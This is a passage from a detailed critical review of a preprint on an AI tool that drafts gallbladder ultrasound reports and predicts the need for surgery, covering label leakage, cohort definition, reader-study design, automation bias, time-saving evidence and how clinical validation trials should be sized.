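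Running every version ten times with different examples would show how much of the gap is real. An ordinary statistical model fitted to all 1,736 training patients would also be a useful comparison. It would produce a risk score with an adjustable threshold, unlike Llama's "Yes" or "No" answers.

### Clues from after the scan

Guo and colleagues used diagnosis codes that the hospital recorded up to 15 days before or after the ultrasound. In practice, the model would have to make its prediction soon after the scan, before the later codes were available.

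Some of those codes may depend on whether the patient had surgery. Suppose two patients have the same unclear scan. One has surgery, the surgeon finds an inflamed gallbladder, and the hospital records acute cholecystitis. The other improves on antibiotics and goes home with a code for gallstones. A model given these codes can predict who had surgery without identifying who needed it.

Adding the codes to the patient details raised recall from about 0.13 to at least 0.50. Part of this gain is surely legitimate, since a doctor may have diagnosed cholecystitis before the scan. Repeating the test with only the codes available when the radiologist signed the report would separate that part from any gain due to codes added later.

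Guo and colleagues also don't say how soon after the scan an operation had to happen to count, so the "yes" group may mix emergency surgery with planned operations done months later. They don't say that the scan had to come first, either. If some patients had already had their gallbladder removed, the radiologist's report would probably mention it.

The AI reports may have had an unfair advantage of their own. Only 920 of the Johns Hopkins cases were left out of the report writer's training data, so at least 1,250 of the 2,170 patients in the surgery experiment were in it. If the developers drew the 434 test patients at random from the whole group, as they describe, about 390 of those were also in the training data. The drafts for these patients may resemble the radiologists' reports more closely than drafts for new patients would.

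### Who the 2,170 patients were

The preprint describes the group as patients with "confirmed cholecystitis," but its list of codes includes K80.20, which means gallstones without cholecystitis. The list also includes codes for fever, abdominal tenderness, and raised levels of white blood cells and C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation.

The developers based the list on the Tokyo diagnostic criteria, but they do not say that a patient needed a code from each of the three categories (examination, blood tests and imaging). If one code was enough, a patient with a fever from pneumonia could have entered the group. That would help explain why the group is more than twice as large as the number of patients whose reports mention cholecystitis.

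The list may also leave out many typical patients. It gives K81.0 as the code for acute cholecystitis with gallstones, but in the American version of ICD-10 that code is for acute cholecystitis without gallstones. Acute cholecystitis with gallstones, the most common form of the disease, belongs under K80.0, which is not on the list. If the printed list is complete, patients with this form could enter the group only through some other code, such as the one for fever.

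Pisano and colleagues cite an early cholecystectomy rate of 52.7% among patients with acute cholecystitis in the United States, more than three times the rate in the Johns Hopkins group. Severe illness among patients at a large university hospital might explain some of the difference, but the rate would be low regardless if many people in the group did not have cholecystitis.

A mixed group also makes the task easier, because the model can do fairly well just by separating people with an inflamed gallbladder from people with symptomless gallstones or an unrelated fever. Surgeons seldom need help with that once they know the diagnosis. They face a difficult choice between surgery, drainage and waiting when a patient does have cholecystitis, and the experiment does not show how the model performs on those patients alone.

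### Surgery performed and surgery needed

The model was trained to predict whether a patient had an operation, but the abstract refers to patients "requiring" one, and the two often differ. According to *Reappraisal of Real‐World Management of Acute Cholecystitis in Elderly Patients*, doctors tend to depart from the guidelines either by withholding surgery because of a patient's age or by operating after too little assessment.

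Surgical practice also varies between countries. The rate of early surgery was 52.7% in the United States and 15.7% in England. A model trained on examples from an English hospital would answer "no" far more often for the same disease, and would score better for doing so when tested there.

The treatment of patients over 80 shows how this could do harm. Pisano and colleagues describe a study of about 47,500 patients in this age group who were admitted to English hospitals with acute cholecystitis between 1997 and 2012. Only 7.5% had the gallbladder removed during that first stay, so a model that always predicted no surgery would have been right more than 90% of the time. Yet a year later, 27.1% of those who had neither surgery nor drainage had died, compared with 20.8% of those who had surgery.

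Surgeons may have chosen to operate on the stronger patients, so these death rates do not prove that more patients should have had surgery. But Pisano and colleagues do suggest laparoscopic surgery for patients over 80, though they note that the evidence is weak. A tool trained on the English records would recommend against it for almost everyone in that group.

Patients' choices also make the label less reliable. Someone who needs surgery but refuses it counts as a "no," and so does someone who has the operation at another hospital whose records the developers cannot see.

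### How to test surgical advice

A sound test would start with patients who have acute cholecystitis by criteria set in advance, and would give the model only what doctors knew when they chose the treatment. This information should include the severity grade, the date of the first symptoms and the patient's other illnesses. The model would choose between early surgery, drainage, antibiotics with surgery later, and no surgery.

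Several surgeons could judge the same cases without knowing what happened next. Their agreement would show how close each case comes to having a single right answer. For a high-risk patient, a surgeon who follows the Tokyo Guidelines and one who follows Pisano and colleagues may give different answers, and a test should not count either answer as an error.

Agreement with surgeons still would not show that the advice helps patients. Huo and colleagues list outcomes that would:

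- deaths within 90 days and major complications within 30 days
- time in the hospital, and readmission within 90 days
- further procedures and new attacks of gallstone disease within a year
- quality of life after five years.

In the English study, 30-day mortality was slightly higher after surgery (11.6%) than after treatment without surgery or drainage (9.9%), but the order reversed within a year. If surgery caused the later difference, a test that stopped at 30 days would have favored the wrong advice. Old records can't show whether it did, because they don't include how the same patient would have done with the other treatment. A randomized trial could compare the two treatments fairly.

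Testers should also count unnecessary and missed operations separately, because they harm patients in different ways. Pisano and colleagues put the risk of a major complication from laparoscopic cholecystectomy at 6% to 9%, and the risk of death at 0.1% to 1%. A patient who needs the operation but doesn't get it risks a worsening infection or another attack.

No established risk score for acute cholecystitis can yet serve as a benchmark. Pisano and colleagues pooled 12 studies with 6,827 patients to see which models or patient characteristics could predict death, complications or a switch to open surgery. They found the evidence too uncertain to recommend any model, even though the studies measured what happened to patients after the decision, which the Johns Hopkins experiment did not.

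## Checking and correcting the draft

A radiologist has to check and sign the tool's draft before a surgeon or emergency physician acts on it, so safety depends partly on how many errors the radiologist catches. The developers tested whether radiologists could tell that AI wrote the drafts, but not how many errors they caught, so the evidence on catching errors comes from other kinds of scan.

### What there is to correct

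Guo and colleagues name four kinds of correction that a radiologist made to the drafts in their study. In a report on this scan, the errors might look like this:

- False finding: the draft describes a gallstone, but the images show a polyp.
- Wrong location: it puts a cyst in the upper part of the kidney instead of the lower part.
- Wrong severity: it calls a badly swollen gallbladder wall "mildly thickened."
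- Missing finding: it does not mention the fluid around the gallbladder.

A single wrong word in a report can lead to the wrong treatment. *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity*, a study of AI reports on chest X-rays, gives the example of a report that places fluid around the wrong lung, which could lead a doctor to treat the wrong side of the chest.

Omissions are harder to catch than false or misplaced findings because the draft has no sentence about the missing finding to compare with the images. The draft may even describe the gallbladder as normal. To find an omission, the radiologist has to go through the whole scan as if there were no draft. Omissions are probably common if the drafts follow the classifier, which misses most cases of cholecystitis at its chosen threshold.

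The radiologist also has material that the tool lacks, including the images outside its 32 frames and the sonographer's notes. The notes may record a positive Murphy sign, and the radiologist should check every length in the draft against the measurements in them. The tool drafts only the Findings, so the radiologist also has to write the Impression.

### Can radiologists recognize the drafts?

Guo and colleagues call their reader study a Turing test, after Alan Turing's idea of judging a machine by whether people can tell its answers from a person's. They drew 60 cases at random from the Johns Hopkins test set. For each case, readers saw two reports side by side in random order, one from the tool and one from the radiologist who originally interpreted the scan. They picked the report they thought AI had written, then saw the ultrasound images and could change their answer.

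For a second test, a radiologist corrected the drafts for a different set of cases, spending an average of 68 seconds on each. Six new readers then compared the corrected drafts with the original reports in the same two steps. Someone who guessed every time would be right in about half the cases.

| Reports | Correct answers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited drafts | 85% | 76% to 93% |
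| Edited drafts | 46% | 30% to 62% |
| Both kinds, text only | 61% | 34% to 98% |
| Both kinds, with images | 69% | 47% to 88% |

Readers recognized the tool's uncorrected drafts in about 51 of 60 cases on average. The preprint's abstract describes the generated reports as "indistinguishable from expert-written versions in blinded evaluations," but that holds only for drafts that a radiologist had already corrected.

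Even for the edited drafts, the evidence is thin. The confidence interval includes both 50% and 62%, so the readers may have had some ability to recognize the drafts. To show that people can't tell the two apart, the developers would have to decide beforehand how close to 50% is close enough. If they chose 45% to 55%, they would need at least about 400 independent judgments for the confidence interval to fit inside that range.

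The editing may not explain the whole fall from 85% to 46%, because the readers and the cases also changed between the two tests. Giving every reader a mix of edited and unedited drafts would have avoided this problem.

The preprint contradicts itself about whether seeing the images helped readers. According to the text, the difference between 61% and 69% was not statistically significant, but a figure caption says that access to the images significantly improved readers' performance. The caption also says that editing improved performance, although accuracy fell. Experts were right 56% of the time without the images and 69% with them, while trainees were right 68% of the time without them and 64% with them. Guo and colleagues suggest that experts benefit more from seeing the images, but these differences were not significant.

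### Who edited and who judged

Harrison Bai, the study's senior author, edited the drafts. The preprint identifies the editor as HXB, a radiologist with seven years of experience after specialist training. A table lists the study's evaluators, eight attending radiologists and four trainees, by initials that all match names on the author list.

One of the 12 is H.B., who also has seven years of experience. If both tests had six readers, as a chart in the supplement suggests, the table lists enough people only if H.B. was a reader as well as the editor. The preprint does not say which test he would have judged. In the second, he would have been trying to recognize reports he had edited.

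Using authors as readers could bias the results in either direction. They have an interest in the tool's success, but they may also have seen its drafts during development, which would make its writing easier to recognize. Most of them work at Johns Hopkins and may know how their colleagues write. Radiologists with no connection to the project would give less biased results.

### Style and correctness

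A radiologist's report on a healthy patient would be dangerously wrong if it were attached to the scan of a patient with an inflamed gallbladder. Readers in the text-only step would still have no reason to think that AI wrote it.

Showing readers the images helps them notice when a report doesn't fit the scan. But they are still asked who wrote the report, and a reader who finds a mistake has to guess whether a person or a program made it. Readers can also recognize a correct draft as the program's by a stock phrase. So neither the 85% for unedited drafts nor the 46% for edited ones measures accuracy. Guo and colleagues do not report how many errors the drafts contained before or after editing, although the editor must have found many of them while correcting the drafts.

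Asking readers about the content gives a more useful answer. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review, describes a large study of preliminary chest X-ray reports in which readers found 70.5% of the AI reports and 73.3% of the radiologists' reports acceptable. Readers identified missed findings in 18.5% of their evaluations of AI reports and 17.8% of those of radiologists' reports. For false findings, the rates were 11.3% and 9.7%. According to the review, developers of systems for other scans, including brain CT, have also reported that experts could not distinguish AI reports from human ones.

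### The study that supplied the design

Guo and colleagues based their reader study on a Google study, *Collaboration between clinicians and vision–language models in radiology report generation* (Tanno, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), but changed the question. The Google study used Flamingo-CXR, a model that writes chest X-ray reports. Radiologists compared its reports with human ones without knowing which was which, and either chose the more useful one or said neither was better.

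An earlier version, *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models* (Tanno, Barrett and colleagues, 2023), describes the procedure in detail. Sixteen radiologists in India judged X-rays from a United States hospital and from a group of Indian hospitals. In a separate task, they marked each passage they disagreed with and indicated whether the finding itself, its location or its severity was wrong. They also noted whether the error could affect the patient's care and wrote a replacement. The researchers put the replacements into the AI reports and had other radiologists compare the corrected reports with the original human ones.

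In the published study, at least half of the panel rated the AI report as good as or better than the human one in 56.1% of intensive care cases. The share was 77.7% for other patients, and 94% for those whose X-rays showed nothing important. A tool that does well on normal scans can therefore have a high average and still be weak on the patients who most need an accurate report.

The radiologists also found many clinically significant errors in the X-rays from outside intensive care:

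| Where the errors were | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| AI report only | 22.8% |
| Human report only | 14.0% |
| Both reports | 24.8% |
| Neither report | 38.4% |

In all, 47.6% of the AI reports and 38.8% of the human reports contained such an error. An AI draft might prevent some of the errors that only the human made, but the radiologist editing it would have to catch the larger number that only the AI made. Cases with errors in both reports are especially worrying, because a radiologist who would have made the same mistake alone is unlikely to correct it in a draft.

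Error counts like these depend heavily on who checks the reports. In the 2023 version, the AI reports on abnormal Indian X-rays averaged 0.12 errors each, and the human reports averaged 0.15.

Editing improved the AI reports but did not always make them as good as the original human reports. Among the Indian cases that needed a correction, at least one of two radiologists rated the AI report equal to or better than the original in 63% of cases before editing and 80% after. For the American cases, the share rose from 54% to 66%. This standard is easy to meet, because even if each radiologist independently preferred the original half the time, at least one would rate the AI report equal or better in 75% of cases.

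Tanno and colleagues suggest several reasons why the edited reports did not do better. Radiologists disagree with one another, and some of the edits were poor, such as one that replaced a whole sentence with the word "Cardiomegaly." A person may also write a worse report with AI than without it, by trusting the draft too much or too little.

### What 99.6% could mean

In the university's release, Carlson gives a much higher figure, a 99.6% rate of correct diagnoses in 100 reports that people reviewed by hand. This rate must count something smaller than a report, because the share of 100 reports with every diagnosis right would be a whole-number percentage.

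The 99.6% rate may be based on every yes-or-no decision about a condition. The release lists 16 diagnoses, so 100 reports would contain 1,600 decisions, and the rate would mean six or seven errors. Each condition the tool correctly treats as absent would count as a correct decision, and most conditions are absent in most patients.

The preprint's detection results show how much this can raise a score. The table below applies the classifier's sensitivity and specificity for each of its 18 conditions to 100 patients like those at Johns Hopkins:

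| | Conditions present | Conditions absent | All decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 332 | 1,468 | 1,800 |
| Classifier correct | 163 | 1,392 | 1,555 |
| Share correct | 49% | 95% | 86% |

The classifier finds about half of the abnormalities, but it scores 86% because the score also counts conditions it correctly marks as absent. A program that marked every condition absent would score 82%.

This way of counting explains only part of the difference. The classifier in the preprint would make about 245 errors in 1,800 decisions, while a rate of 99.6% would mean seven or eight. If the figure in the release is based on the same kind of decision, the published tool must be far better than the one in the preprint, or the 100 cases must have been much easier.

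The 99.6% figure might also measure something other than how well the tool reads an ultrasound, such as how accurately Llama extracted the diagnoses from radiologists' reports. The preprint includes no manual check of the extracted diagnoses, and a journal's reviewers could well have asked for one. An extraction accuracy of 99.6% would be plausible, since GPT-4o came close to it on X-ray reports.

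Even if the figure does describe the tool's diagnoses, the tool could still have a serious weakness. About eight or nine of 100 Johns Hopkins patients have cholecystitis. A tool could miss six of them, get every other decision right and still score 99.6%. The number of missed and false diagnoses for each condition would show whether the tool has such a weakness. It would also help to know whether the reviewers saw the AI's answer before forming their own opinion, because people tend to agree with a suggestion they have already seen.

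### When the AI is wrong

Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed these ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

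| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with correct advice | Correct ratings with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group gave the right rating less than half the time when the advice was wrong. The results may not apply directly to the ultrasound tool, because the radiologists saw a suggested category rather than a written report, and a real product might be wrong more or less often than 12 times in 40. According to the review, fluent, confident text could also make the bias stronger, though it found no study that had tested this directly.

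There is no comparable experiment in ultrasound. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, notes that the controlled evidence comes from mammography, chest X-rays and pathology. In the chest X-ray research, clinicians followed wrong advice even after the researchers told them the system was unreliable, so a warning label on the drafts may not be enough.

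An eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues, described in Diagnostic Imaging (2026), found that radiologists searched an image less thoroughly when an AI wrongly reported nothing suspicious. They handled false alarms much better. If this tool's draft leaves out an inflamed gallbladder, it could also make the radiologist less likely to do the full search that would reveal the omission.

However, people do not always defer to AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader reviewed an initial opinion from either a radiologist or an AI. The odds that the final decision corrected a wrong initial opinion were about twice as high when that opinion came from the AI. But the AI raised more false alarms, so final accuracy was lower with the AI as first reader (80.8%) than with a radiologist (85.0%).

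AI advice can also improve accuracy overall and still mislead some readers. *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation* covers 500 readings of brain MRI cases by radiologists with and without suggestions from the language model DeepSeek-R1. With the suggestions, the radiologists' accuracy rose from about 77% to 93%. They changed their diagnosis in 128 readings, 104 times from wrong to right and 24 times from right to wrong.

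### Experiments with drafts

Few experiments have measured how well radiologists correct a full written draft. The closest is *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024), a pilot study in which three readers reported on 20 chest CT scans, half with a draft and half with the usual template, which describes a normal scan. The researchers had GPT-4 write the drafts from the original reports and add one to three errors to the drafts for half of the cases. An independent radiologist then checked the final reports for clinically significant errors.

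The reports that began as drafts averaged 0.27 such errors, and those that began as templates averaged 0.38. That is about eight errors in 30 reports and 11 in 29, too few to show a real difference. Acosta and colleagues do not report how many of the planted errors the readers corrected, which would be the most direct measure of automation bias. Apart from the planted errors, the drafts came from real radiologists' reports, so they may have been better than a real tool's. Several of the researchers work for a company that develops radiology AI.

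The template also omits findings for any patient with an abnormality, and radiologists correct it every day. But they know that it contains no information about the patient. An AI draft that correctly describes a fatty liver and a kidney cyst gives the impression that the tool has assessed the gallbladder as well.

Larger studies in hospitals have found no loss of quality, though they did not plant errors in the drafts. In *From Bench to Bedside* (2025), junior radiologists who edited AI drafts of chest X-ray reports scored 4.27 for agreement with expert judgment, compared with 4.09 for those who wrote their own. A senior radiologist then corrected all the reports before the hospital issued them. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) studied 11,980 X-ray readings with AI drafts in ordinary care and found no change in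 clinical accuracy as rated by radiologists. Rare but serious mistakes might still not show up in an average like this.

### Ways of presenting a draft

The form of the draft may affect how well people check it. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze*, Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025) had two medical students and six radiologists in training report on the same 35 chest X-rays in three ways. They wrote free text, filled in a form with a severity grade for each finding, and corrected a form that AI had already filled in. The researchers told them that the AI could make mistakes.

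Readers' agreement with a panel of six experts (kappa) was 0.58 with free text, 0.60 with an empty form and 0.71 with the form the AI had filled in. The AI alone scored 0.81, so the readers' changes made its answers worse on average. Khoobi and colleagues see this as a sign that the readers examined the suggestions critically, which may be true, but the readers also rejected good advice. Most of the readers' gain came from finding more abnormalities, and the least experienced readers improved the most.

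A form would make the ultrasound tool's missed findings easier to check for because it has a line for every condition. If the tool misses a case of cholecystitis, the form would show "cholecystitis: none", which the radiologist can check, whereas a free-text draft might not mention cholecystitis at all. The tool's classifier already produces the 18 answers that the form would need. However, busy radiologists may leave incorrect "none" entries unchanged, and Khoobi and colleagues did not test this with planted errors.

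Acosta and colleagues highlighted every abnormal finding in their drafts, correct or not. This makes false findings easy to locate but doesn't draw attention to omissions. They did not test drafts without highlighting, so its effect is unknown.

Showing people why the AI gave its answer has been less successful. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians who received systematically biased predictions were right 61.7% of the time. Adding explanations raised this to 63.9%, which was not a significant improvement. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a more recent experiment in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, with AI advice, and with advice plus heatmaps of the areas that had influenced the AI. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one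 category, and the radiologists often followed the wrong ones. The ultrasound classifier could show which frames counted most toward its result, but a radiologist who looks only at those frames may miss an abnormality in the others.

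## Measuring whether drafts save time

Bai argues for the tool by saying that radiologists need the time. Demand for imaging is rising, radiologists are leaving the field, and Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people over 65, pays them less than it used to. Most of these claims hold up, but they only explain why saving time would be welcome. The developers did not measure whether the tool saves time, and the studies that did measure time savings used other kinds of scan.

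### Workload, departures and pay

The share of US radiologists who leave practice each year rose from 1.1% in 2014 to 2.0% by 2019, before the pandemic, and 2.5% in 2022, according to a workforce column from the American College of Radiology (ACR). The number of radiologists still grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. According to the column, the workforce is strained partly because imaging volumes grew faster.

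Other counts show less growth. AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* reports an increase of only 12% between 2010 and 2022, which barely kept up with the population. AuntMinnie's *Attrition isn’t to blame for radiologist shortage in U.S* describes a study of Medicare billing data from 2019 to 2024 by Rosenkrantz and Cummings of NYU Langone. They found that radiologists leave at a lower rate than other healthcare providers, and concluded that attrition is not a primary cause of the shortage.

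The shortage will probably last. The ACR column cites a projection that the workforce will be 20.9% larger in 2055 if departures stay at their recent rate, while imaging will grow by between 17% (MRI) and 25% (CT). The column also cites a federal forecast that there will be enough radiologists to meet 90% of demand in 2038. Each radiologist would have to do about 11% more work to close that gap.

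A drafting tool for one kind of scan can save a radiologist very little time overall. If right upper quadrant ultrasounds take up 5% of an eight-hour day, or 24 minutes, and drafts cut the time for each by 15%, the radiologist saves less than four minutes a day.

The claim about pay is correct after adjusting for inflation. Healthcare Innovation's *Report Finds Substantial Decrease in Radiologist Reimbursement* describes a study in which Medicare's payments to radiologists per beneficiary rose by 4% between 2005 and 2021 but fell by 24.9% in real terms. The ACR, which lobbies for higher payment, founded the institute behind the study. Medicare's rates for most physicians will fall by 2.31% on average in 2027, according to KFF's *Medicare Physician Payments* (2026), mostly because a one-year increase of 2.5% expires, though Congress could still replace that increase.

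Medicare pays for each service, so a radiologist who reports faster can earn back some of the lost income by reading more scans. Hospitals may therefore use any time saved to get more scans read rather than to have each one examined more closely.

### What the 68 seconds measured

Bai took an average of 68.4 ± 21.0 seconds to correct each of the tool's drafts. Guo and colleagues did not time anyone writing the same reports without a draft. They call it "plausible" that editing is much faster than writing from scratch, but acknowledge that they did not measure the saving and leave that to future work.

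They also do not specify what the 68 seconds include. An average Johns Hopkins case has about 65 images, so a radiologist who looked at all of them and corrected the text in that time would have had roughly one second per image. The figure more likely covers correcting the text and glancing at the scan a few times. Bai also helped build the tool and may have known its usual mistakes, which would make him faster than a radiologist seeing its drafts for the first time.

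The preprint also gives times from the Turing test, which are easy to mistake for reporting times. Readers averaged 1.18 minutes per case with unedited drafts and 1.82 minutes with edited ones. A caption attributes the increase to deeper review and proofreading, but these readers were only trying to pick out the AI's report. The edited drafts were harder to recognize, which could by itself explain the extra time. The caption also puts the difference at 0.85 minutes, although the two averages differ by 0.64.

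### Why editing time is not enough

Whether a draft saves time depends on everything the radiologist does between opening the scan and signing the report. In the example below, the 68-second figure comes from the preprint and the other numbers are invented.

| Step | Usual template | AI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Look through the images | 180 s | 180 s |
| Write or edit the Findings | 100 s | 68 s |
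| Write the Impression | 20 s | 20 s |
| Go back to the images to check doubtful statements | 0 s | 24 s |
| Total | 300 s | 292 s |

The 24-second figure is based on the assumption that one draft in five contains a statement that takes two minutes to check, such as a kidney cyst that the radiologist did not see. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's center for AI in medical imaging, similarly argues that programs that mark abnormalities can slow radiologists down because someone has to sort the true detections from the false ones.

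Here the draft saves 8 seconds out of 300. If the template lets the radiologist finish the Findings in 70 seconds, the draft adds 22 seconds instead. Errors the radiologist misses also take time to fix later. If there is one extra error in every 100 reports, and each takes ten minutes for a corrected report and a phone call, that adds an average of 6 seconds per report.

The largest possible saving is also the most worrying. If the radiologist spends 120 seconds on the images instead of 180 because the draft has already described them, the total falls by another minute. Reading time alone doesn't show whether the radiologist found everything faster or stopped looking too soon, so a timing study also needs to measure accuracy.

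### X-ray reports at Northwestern

The best evidence on time comes from Huang and colleagues, whose study of AI-drafted X-ray reports at Northwestern's 12-hospital system also found no change in accuracy. They followed radiologists in ordinary work from November 2023 to April 2024 and compared 11,980 reports written with AI drafts to 11,980 that the same radiologists had written before they began using the drafts. Average documentation time fell by 15.5%, from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds.

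That 29.4-second difference has a margin of error of 21.5 seconds, so the true saving could be from about 8 to 51 seconds. Over all the drafted reports, the average saving adds up to about 98 hours. This agrees with the researchers' estimate of 12 fewer shifts, but not with the "over 63" hours they give in the same sentence.

Radiologists later corrected 16 of the reports written without drafts (0.13%) and 17 of those written with them (0.14%). The similar rates are reassuring about errors that someone noticed, but with so few corrections, even a 50% increase could have gone undetected. Neither count includes errors that nobody noticed.

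The study was not randomized. Huang and colleagues timed a control group of radiologists who did not use the drafts, and their times did not change over the same period. That rules out some other explanations for the speedup, such as faster software for everyone. But radiologists had to select the draft from a menu of templates, so they may have chosen it for X-rays that looked simple. Several of the researchers hold or have applied for patents.

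Radiologists changed far more of the text in drafts for X-rays of other body parts than in drafts for chest X-rays. The median word error rate, which counts words added, deleted or replaced relative to the length of the draft, was 0.63 for other body parts and 0.31 for chest X-rays. Yet the researchers found no significant difference in the time saved. An imperfect draft may therefore help even when the radiologist rewrites much of it, perhaps because it supplies the structure.

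### Larger savings from smaller studies

*Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026) reports a much bigger effect at Changi General Hospital in Singapore. Eight radiologists read a total of 1,054 chest X-rays in two sessions at least four weeks apart. In the first session, they read the X-rays in order of arrival. In the second, AI sorted the list by urgency and helped write the reports. The median time from opening an X-ray to finishing the report fell 73%, from 2 minutes to 0.53 minutes.

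For X-rays that the study categorized as normal, the median fell from 2 minutes to 12 seconds. That is very little time to open an image, examine it, read a draft and sign, so some radiologists may have relied on the AI's finding that nothing was wrong.

Another weakness is that all the radiologists worked without AI first, so practice could account for some of the gain. If they saw the same X-rays both times, as the paired design suggests, they may also have remembered a few.

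Average turnaround, counted from the start of the session to the finished report, fell even more, from 14.6 hours to 1.4. Drafts and sorting were introduced together, so the study doesn't show how much each contributed. Sorting by urgency should mainly change which X-rays wait, because moving one up the list pushes others down. Faster reporting shortens the wait for every X-ray still in line, but pauses during the first session may also explain part of the drop.

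In the pilot study with planted errors (2024), Acosta and colleagues timed readers as they reported chest CTs, from opening the scan to signing the report. The median time was 573 seconds with a template and 435 seconds with a draft, 24% less. This is early evidence, but the comparison with a template is relevant to ultrasound.

Most of that gain came from one of the three readers:

| Reader | Average with template | Average with draft |
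|---|---|---|
| 1 | 717 s | 398 s |
| 2 | 361 s | 322 s |
| 3 | 947 s | 1,015 s |

The third reader's median time fell slightly, from 904 to 879 seconds, so a few very slow cases probably raised the average. Stopping to investigate the planted errors would produce this pattern, but the study was too small to show whether they were the cause. The readers rated how likely they were to recommend the system to colleagues at 5, 9 and 10 out of 10.

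In a study covered in Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* (2025), Eun Kyoung Hong of Mass General Brigham and colleagues also found that AI-written chest X-ray reports cut radiologists' interpretation time by about a quarter. The radiologists accepted more of the AI's reports as the trial went on. They may have learned to use the tool well, or they may have checked it less, and questions about accuracy remain, according to the article.

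*NV-Reason-CT* (Myronenko, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for chest and abdominal CT, built mainly at the chipmaker NVIDIA. In a preliminary study, expert radiologists' average "reported" time for interpreting scans and writing reports was 50% lower with the model. The word "reported" suggests that the radiologists estimated their own times, which is weaker evidence than a software log.

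AI does not always make reading faster. *Improving Early Prostate Cancer Detection Through Artificial Intelligence*, a systematic review, lists reading times from studies of prostate MRI:

| Study | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Giannini and colleagues | 170 s | 66 s |
| Labus and colleagues | 157 s | 150 s |
| Mehralivand and colleagues | 242 s | 280 s |
| Sun and colleagues, first study | 423 s | 185 s |
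| Sun and colleagues, second study | 250 s | 130 s |

The reviewers could not combine these results because the studies defined reporting time differently. Averaging the savings from the X-ray and CT studies is risky for the same reason.

### Why ultrasound may be different

An RUQ ultrasound usually has dozens of images, while a chest X-ray has one or two. A draft can shorten the writing, but the radiologist still has to look at the scan. If an ultrasound report takes five minutes, saving 29 seconds, as Northwestern's radiologists did, would cut the time by about 10% instead of 15.5%. Checking a draft also takes longer when the evidence for one sentence could be anywhere in several loops.

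In many departments, the sonographer fills in a worksheet with the measurements and a first impression of each organ, and the radiologist starts from that. The tool's draft would therefore have to save time compared with starting from the worksheet, rather than from scratch. It could even add a step, since the tool does not see the worksheet and the radiologist would have to resolve any disagreement between the two.

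Templates also limit how much time a draft can save. The templates used at Johns Hopkins already need little typing where the organs are normal. The abnormal parts take longer to write, but the tool is most likely to get those parts wrong. The large effect found in Singapore for normal X-rays would apply to few Johns Hopkins patients, who average several abnormal findings each.

Northwestern's model had advantages that the ultrasound tool lacks. It received the reason for the exam, an earlier X-ray for comparison and the name of the radiologist who would sign the report. The name may have helped it match that radiologist's style. The model also wrote the conclusion, which the ultrasound tool leaves to the radiologist.

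AI may save more time by guiding the scan than by drafting the report. Radiology Business' *AI guidance reduces exam time by 34% for novice ultrasound operators* describes software that helps people scan the shoulder. A similar gain in RUQ scanning would shorten the examination itself, which a drafting tool does not do. For a patient in the emergency department, half a minute of reporting time is also small compared with the roughly two hours between the bedside and radiology scans at Evans and colleagues' hospital.

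A fair test of the drafts would randomly assign scans to the tool or the usual template, with the worksheet available in both groups. Researchers would measure the time from opening the scan to signing the whole report, including the Impression, and count errors and later corrections.

Such a test would need many scans because some take far longer to report than others. If reporting times have a standard deviation of 150 seconds, detecting an average saving of 20 seconds with 80% power at a 5% significance level would take about 880 scans in each group. The Johns Hopkins collection grew by about 1,240 usable cases a year, so one hospital system of that size could finish in roughly a year and a half.

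## Testing and approving the tool for hospital use

The tool is still a research project. Guo and colleagues tested it on old scans from patients whom doctors had already treated, so its mistakes could not affect anyone's care. They call an evaluation in real emergency care "the next critical step." They don't mention a registered trial, an application to a regulator or any hospital that uses the tool.

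### Running the tool silently

A hospital could begin by running the tool on every right upper quadrant scan from its emergency department without showing anyone the results. This would measure the tool's accuracy at almost no risk to patients. The test should include the poor-quality scans that the developers left out.

Pathology can confirm the diagnosis in patients who have surgery. For everyone else, doctors who have not seen the tool's results could check the records after 30 days for later scans, return visits and operations.

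Without that follow-up, the tool would look better than it is. Suppose 100 patients have cholecystitis and the tool flags 70 of them. Surgeons operate on 60 of those 70 but only 6 of the other 30, because radiologists tend to miss the same faint signs as the tool, and patients with normal reports seldom see a surgeon. The tool flagged 60 of the 66 patients with pathology results, so its sensitivity appears to be 91% when it is actually 70%.

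### How many scans a test needs

The usual formula for the number of patients with the disease is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

where p is the expected sensitivity, d is the margin of error, and 1.96 is the value for 95% confidence. For a sensitivity near 80% and a margin of 5 percentage points, this gives

n = 3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² = 246

Only patients with cholecystitis count toward the 246. At the Johns Hopkins prevalence of 8.5%, a hospital would need about 2,900 scans to find that many.

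| Cholecystitis cases | Scans at 8.5% prevalence | Margin around a sensitivity of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 78 (Johns Hopkins test set) | 920 | 8.9 points |
| 246 | about 2,900 | 5 points |
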